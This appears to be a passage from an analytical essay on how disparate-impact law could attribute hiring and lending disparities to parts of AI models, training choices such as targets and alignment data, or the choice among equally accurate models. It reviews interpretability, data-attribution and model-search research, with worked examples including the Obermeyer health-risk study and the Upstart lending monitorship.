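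The researchers then changed only what the user said about race, gender or income. Gemma-2-2B gave white and Black users higher competence scores than Hispanic and Asian users, while Gemma-2-9B gave relatively high scores to Black, Hispanic and low-income users. Income also affected the answers, but their reading level barely changed with race or gender, so a test of outputs alone would have missed most of these differences. When the user stated a relevant occupation, the differences shrank in two of the models but often grew in Gemma-2-9B.

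The hiring test used the same 111 CVs as Karvonen and Marks. Fuentes and Mueller raised or lowered the models' internal values along the competence direction and counted how many candidates each model would hire.

| Candidates hired | Competence lowered | No change | Competence raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 24.8% | 49.6% | 74.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.7% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.2% | 95.3% | 98.9% |

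These effects are large, but they don't show that the direction explains ordinary decisions. Without intervention, the candidates Gemma-2-2B accepted had an average competence score of 35.07, and those it rejected averaged 34.84. The researchers probably moved the values much further than real CVs do. In Llama-3-8B, rejected candidates often had higher competence scores than accepted ones, and the model seemed to rely more on qualities such as adaptability and teamwork.

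Hiring rates did not differ significantly by race or gender in any of the three models. According to the main text, internal signals still differed between groups in this test, but the appendix lists no significant differences in them. The evidence for hidden differences therefore comes from the workplace questions.

An internal difference that doesn't affect outcomes can't support a disparate-impact claim, because there is no disparity to attribute. It might still be worth an employer's attention. Karvonen and Marks found that biases absent from simple tests appeared once they added ordinary details about a company. An internal difference could be an early warning of such biases.

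### Sparse features and attribution graphs

Researchers find a direction for race or competence by deciding to look for it, whereas sparse autoencoders search for directions without a concept chosen in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's internal values as a combination of a few items from a long list. Each item is called a feature and ideally stands for one recognisable concept. Researchers label a feature by looking at the text that activates it most strongly.

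A sparse feature circuit is a circuit whose units are these features instead of whole neurons or attention heads. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, give a formula for the indirect effect of one feature:

indirect effect = log p(answer | feature as it is) − log p(answer | feature set to zero)

Here p is the probability that the model gives a particular answer. There are too many features to test separately, so researchers estimate their effects with a version of Integrated Gradients, one of the methods covered by the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues. The estimates can be wrong, but researchers can check them by setting the highest-ranked features to zero.

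Shan and Mueller tested whether this approach could remove stereotypes from Gemma-2-9B without making it worse at recognising which names are typical of which groups. They asked the model to match occupations with races and genders. Disabling the features that affected its answers about gender and names reduced occupational stereotypes by about 6% and slightly improved its accuracy on names. But disabling the features that most affected its answers about education increased the bias, and choosing features that merely correlated with the group worked better. These were word-matching tasks, so we can infer little from them about how the model would treat an applicant.

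An attribution graph shows which features are active on a single prompt and how much each contributes to later features and to the output. A researcher can then change a feature and check whether the later ones respond as the graph predicts.

In *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity*, Huang, Yeh and colleagues (2026) describe a speculative design for auditing hiring with such tools. The auditor would take two CVs that differ only in the name of a university, find where the model's internal paths diverge, swap the relevant concept between the two runs and see whether the assessment changes. No published study seems to have applied attribution graphs to actual hiring or lending decisions.

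Medicine provides a more realistic test of sparse features. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, used hospital discharge notes, only 4.3% of which mentioned the patient's race. In two Gemma models, they found a feature that responded to phrases such as "African American" but also to cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration. When they strengthened it, the share of patients the model judged at risk of becoming belligerent rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Strengthening a corresponding feature for white patients had little effect. As in the hiring experiments, the models' explanations never mentioned race as a reason.

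Removing the feature was less successful. When the smaller model invented patients with cocaine abuse, disabling the feature reduced the share who were Black from 88% to 46%, a better result than with an anti-bias instruction. The researchers then gave the models more realistic tasks, such as assessing a patient's risk from hospital notes or deciding whether to give pain medication. Disabling all the race features they had identified made no difference in three of five tests and little in the other two. An instruction to ignore race reduced the bias in four of the five. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in complex cases the model mixes race with medical concepts, so no small set of features contains it.

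These results are less encouraging than Karvonen and Marks's, but the interventions differed. Karvonen and Marks edited a broad difference between groups in every layer, whereas Ahsan and Wallace disabled a few labelled features, mostly in one layer. A broad edit may therefore be better at reducing a bias, but a narrow one, if it worked, would give a claimant something more specific to name.

### Why a claimant might name a mechanism

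The best argument for naming a mechanism is that someone can change it and measure the effect. An expert could run the original and edited models on the same applicants and count the decisions, so a court wouldn't have to rely on the expert's way of dividing up a disparity.

It also avoids some of the assumptions behind causal paths. The researcher can run the network both with and without the change, as with a name swap. No unrecorded factor can interfere inside the network, because the researcher can read and control every value.

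A claimant could also use an edited model at the third stage of a Title VII case, as a less discriminatory alternative that already exists. Karvonen and Marks's edits changed MMLU scores only slightly, which is encouraging, but an employer could fairly object that MMLU doesn't measure how well a model chooses accountants. The claimant would need to show that the edited model predicts job performance about as well as the original.

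It is less clear that an employer "uses" a mechanism in the statute's sense. An employer does not choose a model's attention heads the way Duke Power chose its diploma requirement. Kim and Eisler would presumably say that the employer uses the model and therefore everything in it. That seems reasonable, but the employer still has to know what it is justifying, and a mechanism helps with that only if someone can describe it accurately.

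Descriptions of features can be unreliable. Ahsan and Wallace found a feature in the smaller Gemma model with the published label "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs", but in hospital notes it responded to heart-valve replacements. Other researchers had based the label on different text, for which it was reasonable. A feature labelled "leadership" might similarly respond to something else in applications for warehouse work.

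### From a few prompts to a population of applicants

Nearly all of these studies explain how a model responds to a signal of group membership. The firm's network in the running example does not use names, so neutralising a race direction would not change its disparity.

This limitation comes more from what researchers have studied than from the methods. Patching requires pairs of inputs that differ in one respect, and swapping a name is much easier than removing a career gap while keeping the rest of a CV plausible. With suitable pairs, researchers could look for the circuit that responds to gaps and missing referrals. That circuit would be a better candidate for the practice behind the firm's disparity than any race direction.

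Even then, they would need to show that the circuit matters across all applicants. Suppose they find a circuit on 50 test CVs, and it changes the decision for 90% of the CVs that activate it. If 4% of group A's CVs and 1% of group B's activate it, the circuit adds only 0.9 × (4 − 1) = 2.7 points to the disparity. That would be a small part of a 30-point gap, however convincing the 50 examples were. Disabling the circuit might reduce the gap by even less than 2.7 points if other parts of the network can produce the same rejections.

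A claimant would also struggle to do any of this without the model's weights. In *Mobley*, the court has not even ordered Workday to hand over its own bias test results. A developer has the weights and knows how the model was trained. Vig and colleagues measured an average total effect of about 112 on their occupation sentences in the smallest standard GPT-2 and 0.117 in an untrained copy with random parameters, so the bias came from training.

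## The view that a choice made in training is the practice

Developers choose which past cases a network learns from, which outcome it learns to predict, and what stages of training it goes through, though they don't choose any of its weights. A person made each of these choices and could have made it differently, which isn't true of an attention head.

A developer can also test such a choice directly by changing it, retraining the model and measuring the disparity. Each test requires a full training run, so the evidence is much better for a few large choices than for millions of small ones.

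### Predicting cost instead of illness

The clearest success comes from health care. US health systems run programmes that give extra nursing support and appointments to patients with complex needs, and many use commercial software to find those patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one widely used product at a large academic hospital, using 2013–2015 records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The software gave each patient a risk score. Patients above the 97th percentile were automatically identified for the programme, and doctors considered anyone above the 55th.

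Among patients scored at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. The software, which did not use race, had learned to predict how much each patient's care would cost, and Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than white patients with the same number of illnesses. The researchers suggest that poverty, distrust and doctors' biases reduce the care that Black patients receive.

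They then trained three new models on the same patients, again without race, and changed only the target, which is the outcome a model learns to predict. The table describes the 3% of patients with the highest scores from each model.

| Target | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
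| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target from cost to illness nearly doubled the Black share of the top group. The paper's better-known figures, a rise from 17.7% to 46.5%, come from a separate simulation of closing the gap in health. Obermeyer and colleagues took the original software's top group and replaced healthier white patients with sicker Black patients until the patients on either side of the cut-off were equally ill. No actual change of target closed that gap.

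Researchers can rarely attribute a disparity to one choice this confidently. The manufacturer's choice can be stated in one sentence, and the hospital's records contained both costs and illnesses for every patient, so the researchers could substitute one target for the other. They could also rule out the obvious rival explanation, that the software predicted costs badly for Black patients. At the median score, Black patients later incurred costs of $5,147 and white patients $4,995, so the software was predicting costs as its developers had trained it to do.

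The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers on a version that kept the inputs and the training process but predicted a combination of health and cost. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

A four-fifths test would have found no adverse impact on Black patients, which limits this example as a model for an employment case. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of the original software's top group, so the software selected them at about 1.6 times the white rate. The harm appears only in a comparison of equally sick patients, and a claimant in a hiring case would similarly need some independent measure of who could do the job.

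Changing the target may also be harder in hiring. Obermeyer and colleagues note that hiring algorithms predict employment decisions or supervisors' ratings, both of which reflect existing biases. The firm in the running example could try to predict job performance instead. But if its recruiters always rejected applicants with a career gap and no referral, the firm has no record of how such people perform.

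### Estimating the effect of one training example

A training set may contain millions of examples, any of which could contribute to a disparity. Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025) observe in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* that few substantial efforts in health care have addressed bias at the data level.

Data attribution estimates how a model would have behaved if its developers had removed or reweighted particular training examples. The direct approach is to remove one example, retrain and compare, but doing this for each of 50,000 past applications takes 50,000 training runs. Influence functions estimate the same effect from a single trained model. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted them from an older branch of statistics.

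The estimate uses these quantities:

- θ̂ is the list of parameters that training produces.
- L(zᵢ, θ) is the loss on training example zᵢ, which is large when the model's output is far from the recorded answer.
- D(θ) is the disparity. It has to change smoothly with the parameters, so an analyst would use the difference between the groups' average predicted chances of acceptance instead of counting acceptances.
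- ∇ stands for a gradient, a list of how fast a quantity changes as each parameter increases.
- H, the Hessian, is a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average loss curves around θ̂.

The derivation has four steps:

1. Training ends where the average loss is lowest. At that point the gradients of the n examples' losses cancel out, so (1/n) Σ ∇L(zⱼ, θ̂) = 0.
2. Without example i, the remaining gradients no longer cancel. They add up to −(1/n) ∇L(zᵢ, θ̂), and the parameters have to move until the total is zero again.
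3. A small move Δθ changes the total by about HΔθ. The move that restores zero is therefore Δθ ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(zᵢ, θ̂).
4. Multiplying this move by the gradient of the disparity gives the effect of removing the example:

change in D ≈ (1/n) ∇D(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(zᵢ, θ̂)

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The last gradient measures how strongly example i pulled on each parameter. The inverse Hessian converts that pull into a change in the parameters, which is larger in directions where the other examples constrain them less. The gradient of D converts that change into a change in the disparity (the ᵀ means multiplying matching entries and adding them up). The factor 1/n reflects that the example is one of n.

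Suppose a model has one parameter, the number of points it deducts for a career gap, and learns it by averaging the deductions that recruiters made in 100 past cases. The average is 10. Half of group A and a quarter of group B have gaps, so the groups' average scores differ by 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 points. In one of those cases, a recruiter deducted 50. If the loss is half the squared error, H is 1 and that case's gradient is 10 − 50 = −40. The formula predicts that removing the case will change the difference in scores by 0.25 × (−40)/100 = −0.1 points. Recalculating the average without the case gives a change of −0.101 points.

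Koh and Liang used the formula to predict the loss on a single test case. For the 500 most influential examples, the predictions closely matched the results of retraining a simple model that recognises handwritten digits. The same formula applies to disparities because it works for any smooth function of the model, as Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) explain in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*. *IFFair* (2025) applies the idea to fairness by adding up an example's influence on everyone in a demographic group, then reweighting the examples.

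### Datamodels and TRAK

Datamodels replace the calculus with a large experiment. A researcher trains many models, each on a different random subset of the data, and records every model's output for one person. A linear regression then estimates how much each training example raises or lowers that output:

predicted output for person z = Σ τ(z)ᵢ, summed over the examples i in the training subset

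Here τ(z)ᵢ is the weight of example i for person z. Because the prediction is a sum, an analyst can average each training example's weight over group B, do the same for group A and subtract. The result is that example's weight for the gap in average outputs.

*Datamodels* (2022) tested the method on networks that classify small photographs. The researchers trained 100 networks on the same subset and averaged their outputs, and the linear predictions matched those averages almost perfectly. This is surprising, given how complicated neural network training is. *DsDm* (2024) explains that the method takes a lot of compute, because each data point in the regression requires training a model.

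TRAK is a cheaper way to estimate the same weights. Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024), in *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, describe how it works:

1. Train a model and calculate the gradient of its output for each training example and each person of interest.
2. Compress each gradient, which has one entry per parameter, into a much shorter list by multiplying it by a table of random numbers.
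3. Score each training example by how closely its compressed gradient aligns with the person's, after adjusting for the other examples that pull in the same direction and for the model's confidence.
4. Repeat with other models and average the scores. Jain and colleagues used 100 models, each trained on half the data.

### Retraining without the blamed examples

An attribution score is only an estimate until someone removes the examples and retrains the model. Jain and colleagues did this for models that perform badly on some groups. In one task, the model judged from a photograph whether a person was young or old. The training set had about 40,000 photographs of young women and old men, but only 10,000 of old women and young men, so the model could do well by using gender to predict age.

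The researchers used TRAK to score each training photograph by its effect on every group, giving more weight to the groups with the highest losses. They then removed the photographs with negative scores and retrained. The table shows each model's accuracy on the group where it did worst.

| Task | Original model | After removing blamed examples |
|---|---|---|
| Young or old | 56.7% | 75.6% |
| Blond or not | 45.9% | 90.0% |
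| Land bird or water bird | 57.9% | 87.2% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 67.2% | 76.0% |

For the age task, making the groups equal in size would have required discarding 30,000 photographs and would have raised the worst group's accuracy only to 68.5%. The targeted method needed to remove only about 10,000. Many of the most harmful photographs were mislabeled, apparently because someone had mistaken platinum-blond hair for grey. Retraining without five whole categories, such as young people with grey hair and old people with bushy eyebrows, raised accuracy to 68.4%. This gain was smaller than the targeted method's, but a claimant could describe those categories to a court, unlike a list of 10,000 file names.

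These results concern accuracy, though, and a model can be equally accurate for two groups and still select them at different rates. The network in the running example reproduces the recruiters' decisions perfectly for both groups, so its worst-group accuracy is 100%, but the disparity remains.

*Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation* (2026) looks for changes to biased training labels that would have reversed an individual decision. In its experiments, a method designed to find such changes was faster and more effective than several influence functions.

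### Alignment training as the choice

Developers of language models also choose the stages of training. Pre-training teaches a model to predict ordinary text, and alignment training then uses selected examples to make it follow instructions and behave as people prefer. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) tested how alignment training affects hiring decisions.

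The researchers studied 29 models, 20 with alignment training and nine without. For each of 177 occupations, covering nearly half of US employment, they invented 100 candidates with realistic education, experience and skills. They made eight versions of each CV, each stating a different combination of male or female, white or Black, and disabled or not. They then gave each model 70,800 pairs of CVs from different candidates, and the model chose one from each pair. Because the researchers knew every candidate's qualifications, they could estimate how much weight a model gave to each qualification and to each demographic statement.

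The aligned models selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, Black candidates 8% more often than white ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than candidates without a disability. If a man and a woman are equally qualified, a 13% advantage means choosing the woman about 53 times in 100. Being a woman helped a candidate about as much as an extra year of education, and being Black helped about as much as an extra eight months. All 20 aligned models favoured women and all but two favoured Black candidates, but some models favoured disabled candidates while others disfavoured them.

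These averages differ from the behaviour of human employers. Wang and colleagues compare them with a review of 169 earlier experiments, in which employers responded positively to Black applicants 32% less often than to equally qualified white ones, and to disabled applicants 41% less often than to others. Women had a 4% advantage.

To isolate the effect of alignment, the researchers compared ten aligned models with their pre-trained versions. Alignment increased the advantage for women by 396% and for Black candidates by 413%, and it increased the penalty for disabled candidates by 152%. These percentages are large partly because the effects in the pre-trained models were tiny. The table converts the estimates for the ten pairs into more familiar units.

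| | Female | Black | Disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in odds of selection, before alignment | +2.6% | +1.9% | −3.4% |
| Change in odds of selection, after alignment | +13.5% | +10.1% | −8.3% |
| Equivalent years of education, before | +1.2 | +0.9 | −1.6 |
| Equivalent years of education, after | +1.3 | +1.0 | −0.9 |

The last two rows complicate the paper's title. Before alignment, the models' choices had almost nothing to do with the candidates' qualifications. Alignment increased the weight on every qualification by between 235% and 352%, so the models became more sensitive to nearly everything on the CV. Relative to education, race and gender mattered only slightly more than before alignment, and disability mattered considerably less. A disabled applicant still does worse with the aligned model, which is what matters for a disparity claim. But a model whose choices barely depend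 on qualifications isn't an attractive alternative for an employer.

Part of the effect came from how the models weighed qualifications. Alignment made the models give women, Black candidates and disabled candidates more credit for the same skills, though disabled candidates benefited least overall. When a CV listed no work experience, alignment added a 5% to 7% penalty for each group. The advantage for women was larger in better-paid occupations, and the disability penalty was larger in occupations where more disabled people work.

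### What the matched pairs establish and what the data suggest

The matched pairs are good causal evidence because they come close to a real intervention. The two models in a pair normally share an architecture and pre-training, so alignment is the main difference between them. (One pair is less closely matched, because it compares Llama 3.3 with the pre-trained version of Llama 3.1.) Comparing the models in each pair establishes the effect of the whole alignment stage, but not which examples or instructions within it were responsible.

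Wang and colleagues examined the alignment data of Olmo 3, the only model family in their sample with fully open training data. They used language models to classify 110,295 safety-related examples and checked samples of the results against human judgments. Disability appeared in 4.6% of the examples, gender in 5.8% and race in 5.1%. Among examples about how people perceive or treat a group, disability appeared 22% less often than gender and 33% less often than race. Among examples that argued for a group's equality, it appeared 34% less often than gender and 40% less often than race.

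It is plausible that a model learns to favour groups whose equality is defended more often in its training data, but the counts are weak evidence for this. They cover only about 5% of the examples in that dataset and one model family. With only three groups, disability could easily come last in both the data and the hiring results by coincidence. The order of the other two groups also doesn't fit the explanation, since race had more of the relevant content than gender, but alignment helped women more than Black candidates across the ten pairs. Measurements of the largest Olmo 3 model's internal values do put race ahead of gender, which fits the explanation better.

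Nobody in this study removed or added any data. A convincing test would be to add examples about disability to Olmo 3's alignment data, repeat the training and check whether the penalty shrank. Because the data are open, other researchers could try it.

Like a name swap, the experiment measured only the direct effect of a candidate's stated identity.

### When the effects of examples don't add up

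The running example shows a serious weakness in attributing a disparity to individual examples. The firm's network fits every past decision perfectly, so the gradient of each example's loss is zero or close to zero, and the influence formula gives every example a score of about zero. These scores are correct for single removals, since removing one rejected applicant changes nothing while thousands of similar cases remain. But if the firm removed every applicant who had both a gap and no referral, only acceptances would be left, and a retrained network would probably accept everyone. The 30-point disparity would disappear, even though the individual scores sum to about zero.

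Real training sets often have similar redundancy. Heo and colleagues show that adding up individual influences underestimates the effect of removing a group of similar examples. Their correction includes a term for every pair of examples:

change in D ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ ∇Dᵀuᵢ + (1/2n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ uᵢᵀ H_D uⱼ

Here uᵢ = H⁻¹ ∇L(zᵢ, θ̂) is example i's effect on the parameters after accounting for how much the other examples counteract it, and H_D is the curvature of the disparity with respect to the parameters. The second sum measures how much the group's members change the disparity in the same way.

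They compared both versions with actual retraining on six combinations of data and model, using groups of similar examples to make the test difficult. The ordinary estimate correlated strongly with the true effects in an easy case but hardly at all in the harder ones. TRAK did about as well as the ordinary estimate. The correction raised the correlation in all six cases, by as much as 0.67. It wouldn't help with the running example, however, because it starts from the same individual gradients, which are all zero.

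The near-perfect predictions in *Datamodels* need not conflict with this, because they were tested on random subsets of the training data. A claimant would want to know the effect of a particular set, such as one manager's decisions or all applications from before 2015. The examples in such a set probably resemble one another, and adding up the effects of individual examples works worst when they are similar.

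### Noise and deep networks

Retraining is also noisy. Two runs on identical data can produce different models because the starting parameters and the order of the examples are random. Suppose this randomness gives a model's disparity a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and an analyst believes that a batch of examples adds 0.1 points. To distinguish that effect from chance, the analyst would need to train about 800 models with the batch and 800 without it.

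Large networks also violate the assumptions behind the influence formula. The derivation requires a bowl-shaped loss, with a single lowest point that training has reached. As Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) explain in *Under the Influence*, neural networks usually have a more irregular loss, and developers rarely train them to a minimum. Mathematical adjustments can make the formula usable, but they change what it estimates.

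Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether influence functions find the right data anyway. They trained small language models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained others without the sentences that showed a particular grammatical pattern or linked the two parts of a fact. This confirmed which abilities depended on those sentences. They then counted how many of the influence functions' ten highest-ranked examples came from the removed set.

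For one grammatical pattern, up to 86% of the highest-ranked examples were the right kind. For reflexives such as "himself", the best method reached only 30%, while an ordinary keyword search found the right kind every time. For facts, the best result was 35%. Many of the other examples were still indirectly relevant. For instance, "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself".

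Such indirect evidence would be awkward in a discrimination case. A model might learn to distrust career gaps from novels, news stories and advice columns that never mention hiring. The researchers warn that influence functions can misidentify the data behind a behaviour and lead to "unwarranted blame". They trained small models, each only once, so the figures may not apply to commercial systems.

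Better methods may overcome some of these problems. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) describes MAGIC, which differentiates through the entire training process to calculate how a model's output depends on the weight of each training example. MAGIC does not assume that training reached a minimum, and its predictions almost perfectly match the effects of removing data.

MAGIC also holds the randomness fixed. According to *MAGIC* (2025), most data attribution predicts how a newly trained model would behave, whereas this method predicts how one specific model would have behaved with different data. A prediction about the specific model seems closer to what a court needs at the first stage of a Title VII case, because the employer used that model to reject people. A prediction about a newly trained model matters more for a remedy, because a developer ordered to remove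 data will have to train a new one.

### Who made the choice and who can examine it

All these methods need the training data, which outsiders rarely see. Obermeyer and colleagues had unusual access to a commercial system's target as well as its inputs and outputs, and they say that without such access researchers can "only guess" at the mechanism behind a disparity. An outsider can still sometimes test a whole training stage without the data, as Wang and colleagues did, but only if the developer has released the model from before that stage.

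The target is therefore often the best training choice to name as the practice. A developer can state it in a few words, an expert can understand it without examining millions of examples, and one retraining run may be enough to show a large effect. Naming the target also gives the employer something specific to justify, such as ranking applicants by how closely they resemble people whom earlier managers hired.

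But the employer may not have made the choice. A company that screens CVs with a general-purpose language model had no say in its alignment training and may not know what the developer did. Title VII applies to a practice the employer "uses", so the fact that the developer made the choice is probably not a complete defence. An employer that buys a written test hasn't chosen the questions either, but it still has to justify using the test. Who made the choice matters more for the remedy, because an employer that cannot retrain a model can usually only reconfigure or replace it.

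## The view that comparing models can replace naming a part

An employer that cannot retrain its model can still replace it, and a claimant who can identify a better replacement may not need to explain the original. On this view, the practice is the employer's decision to use one model when it could have used another that worked about as well with a smaller disparity. If the firm in the running example could have used a network with a disparity of 16 points instead of 30, its choice added 14 points, whatever happens inside either network.

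This also gives the claimant a more realistic baseline than a lottery, because the comparison is with something the employer could have adopted.

### Many models with the same accuracy

The view depends on model multiplicity, which means many models can predict an outcome equally well while disagreeing about individuals. *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ten people. If the best achievable model gets one person wrong, there can be ten equally good models, each wrong about a different person.

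Errors can also fall unevenly between groups. Suppose groups A and B each have 100 applicants, 50 in each group could do the job, and two models each make 40 mistakes.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Capable people rejected | 20 in A, 0 in B | 10 in A, 10 in B |
| Unsuitable people passed | 0 in A, 20 in B | 10 in A, 10 in B |
| Pass rate in A | 30% | 50% |
| Pass rate in B | 70% | 50% |
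| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |

Both models make the same number of each kind of mistake, so an employer that looks only at accuracy has no reason to prefer either. But Model 1 has a 40-point disparity and Model 2 has none.

With unlimited data, there would be a single best model. Real data are limited, so many models are nearly equally good, and small decisions and chance determine which one a developer ends up with. Black and colleagues compare development to a tree in which each choice, from the inputs to the number of passes through the training data, leads down one branch. The developer never sees the models on the other branches.

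A search for a better model can be written as an optimisation problem:

minimise |P(pass | A, h) − P(pass | B, h)|

subject to accuracy(h) ≥ accuracy(h₀) − ε

Here h₀ is the current model, h is a candidate to replace it, and ε is the largest acceptable loss of accuracy. Suppose the firm's network is 80% accurate at predicting job performance, and its developers find three alternatives.

| | Accuracy | A passes | B passes | Disparity |
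|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current network | 80.0% | 60% | 90% | 30 points |
| Network P | 80.1% | 64% | 88% | 24 points |
| Network Q | 79.2% | 70% | 86% | 16 points |
| Network R | 76.0% | 82% | 84% | 2 points |

The search selects P if ε is zero, Q if ε is 1 percentage point, and R if ε is 4 points. The avoidable part of the disparity is therefore 6, 14 or 28 points, depending on how much accuracy the law requires the firm to give up.

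### The case for a duty to search

Black and colleagues conclude that a less discriminatory model almost always exists, but that developers are unlikely to find it unless they look. They argue that employers should have to show, as part of their defence at the second stage, that they made a reasonable search, although claimants usually have to produce the alternative at the third. They cite appeals-court decisions from the early 1970s that treated alternatives as relevant to that defence.

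The practical argument for this is strong. Claimants rarely have the applicant data or computing resources to build a rival model, but developers already compare candidate models and would need to measure only one more thing.

"Almost always" is harder to establish, because one successful search doesn't show how often searches will work. Black and colleagues cite the example of Coston and others, who studied a tool for assessing criminal risk. They found models within 1% of the original's accuracy that reduced the racial disparity in selection rates by more than 10%.

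The search for alternatives also depends on how the firm measures accuracy. Its network reproduces its recruiters' past decisions perfectly, so if accuracy means agreement with those decisions, any model that decides any case differently is less accurate. The firm can find an equally accurate alternative only if it measures accuracy against something else, such as job performance. Black and colleagues recognise this problem and say that companies should abandon models whose data are too closely tied to past discrimination, as in some tenant screening, and should not be able to defend them by pointing to a search for alternatives.

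### What a search can and cannot guarantee

An employer might object that a smaller disparity is mathematically impossible without a loss of accuracy. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, work out when that is true. Suppose that 30 of 100 applicants in group A and 50 of 100 in group B could do the job. A perfectly accurate model has a 20-point disparity. To remove it, the employer has to make 20 mistakes, for example by passing 20 unsuitable people from group A, which reduces accuracy to 90%. For ordinary accuracy, their theorem amounts to:

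highest accuracy with no disparity = 1 − (smaller group's share of applicants) × (difference in the groups' rates of capable people)

In this case the limit is 1 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.9, so an employer whose model is 80% accurate can't claim that its disparity is mathematically unavoidable. But the calculation assumes that someone already knows which applicants will succeed, and Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that a developer may not be able to build a reasonable model that reaches the limit.

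They also prove that determining whether a better model exists is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. But with full information about the population, a developer can efficiently get as close as it likes to the smallest possible disparity. Computational difficulty is therefore a poor excuse if the law counts only alternatives that reduce the disparity by some minimum amount.

An exact search is possible for simple models. As Laufer and colleagues describe it, Gillis, Meursault and Ustun's *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (2024) uses mixed-integer programming to search linear classifiers, which add up weighted inputs and apply a cut-off, while limiting the rates of false positives and false negatives. If such a program runs to completion, it either finds the best classifier or proves that none meets the limits. This guarantee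 is stronger than random retraining can give, but it covers only linear classifiers and one fixed dataset.

Guarantees about past data don't automatically extend to future applicants. Laufer and colleagues describe a rule that accepts exactly the people who succeeded in an old dataset and everyone in a newer one. The rule is perfectly accurate on the old data and shows no disparity on the new data, but it is useless. They therefore define a less discriminatory algorithm as one that a court can reasonably project to be at least as accurate as the original, with a significantly smaller disparity. A complicated model that beats a simple one on existing data may not meet this standard.

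They tested a basic search on census data, using models that predict who earns more than $50,000. For each type of model, they trained 10,000 versions by resampling the data or changing the random seed. They repeatedly sampled as many as 100 versions, chose the one with the smallest disparity on one part of the data, and measured its disparity on another. Utility is the share of high earners that the model identifies, minus a weighted share of the others that it wrongly selects. The changes are relative to the average version.

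| Model and search | Change in disparity (points) | Change in utility | Chose the truly lowest-disparity version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, resampled data | −4.5 | −0.011 | 73% |
| Logistic regression, resampled data | −1.7 | −0.019 | 64% |
| Random forest, new seeds | −0.6 | +0.013 | 30% |
| Random forest, resampled data | −1.0 | +0.012 | 37% |

The random forests, which combine many decision trees, improved on both measures, so there isn't always a trade-off. But the reductions were small. On a second dataset, German Credit, no reduction was statistically significant, and the search chose the best version only about 1% of the time, roughly as often as random selection would. That dataset is much smaller and had little disparity to remove.

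More retraining brings diminishing returns. If the disparities of retrained models follow a bell curve, the best of 10 will be about 1.5 standard deviations below the average, the best of 100 about 2.5, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. A developer that wants a much smaller disparity will probably have to change something that affects it more than the seed does.

### The monitoring of Upstart

The most detailed public account of such a search is about consumer loans, where the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has a similar three-stage test. Upstart runs a lending platform whose model considers borrowers' education. In 2020 two advocacy groups, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center, objected that this could disadvantage people of colour. The groups and Upstart agreed to appoint Relman Colfax, a civil rights law firm, as independent monitor.

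Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) describes the monitor's search for alternatives to the model. Using estimates of race derived from surnames and addresses, the monitor found that Black applicants' approval rate was less than 90% of white applicants' rate, which was its threshold for starting a search. It retrained the model with different combinations of inputs and training settings. It would not recommend an alternative that created a significant new disparity for another group.

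Upstart measured performance with a confidential error score, where lower is better. The monitor estimated the standard error of the average score at 10 points, and treated any alternative within 10 points of the current model as comparable.

| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in error score | 4.8 | 15.3 |
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Higher than before | At least 0.90 |
| Change in number of applicants accepting loans | +3.7% | +10.5% |
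| Change in expected profit for lenders and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

The profit estimates assume that Upstart's existing model predicts repayment correctly, which biases the comparison in that model's favour. Relman Colfax concluded that it would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart had updated its system before the analysis was finished. The public report doesn't give the exact approval ratios, so outsiders can't tell how much Model 2 would have helped.

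Upstart eventually adopted nearly all of the monitor's recommendations but rejected its test of comparable performance. According to Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024), Upstart preferred to measure the difference between two models directly, on the same data.

Suppose the current model's error scores in five tests are 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120, and an alternative scores 5 points worse on each. The averages are 100 and 105. The standard error of the first average is about 7, which is more than the 5-point gap, so the models count as comparable under the monitor's approach, whereas Upstart's approach shows that the alternative did worse on every test.

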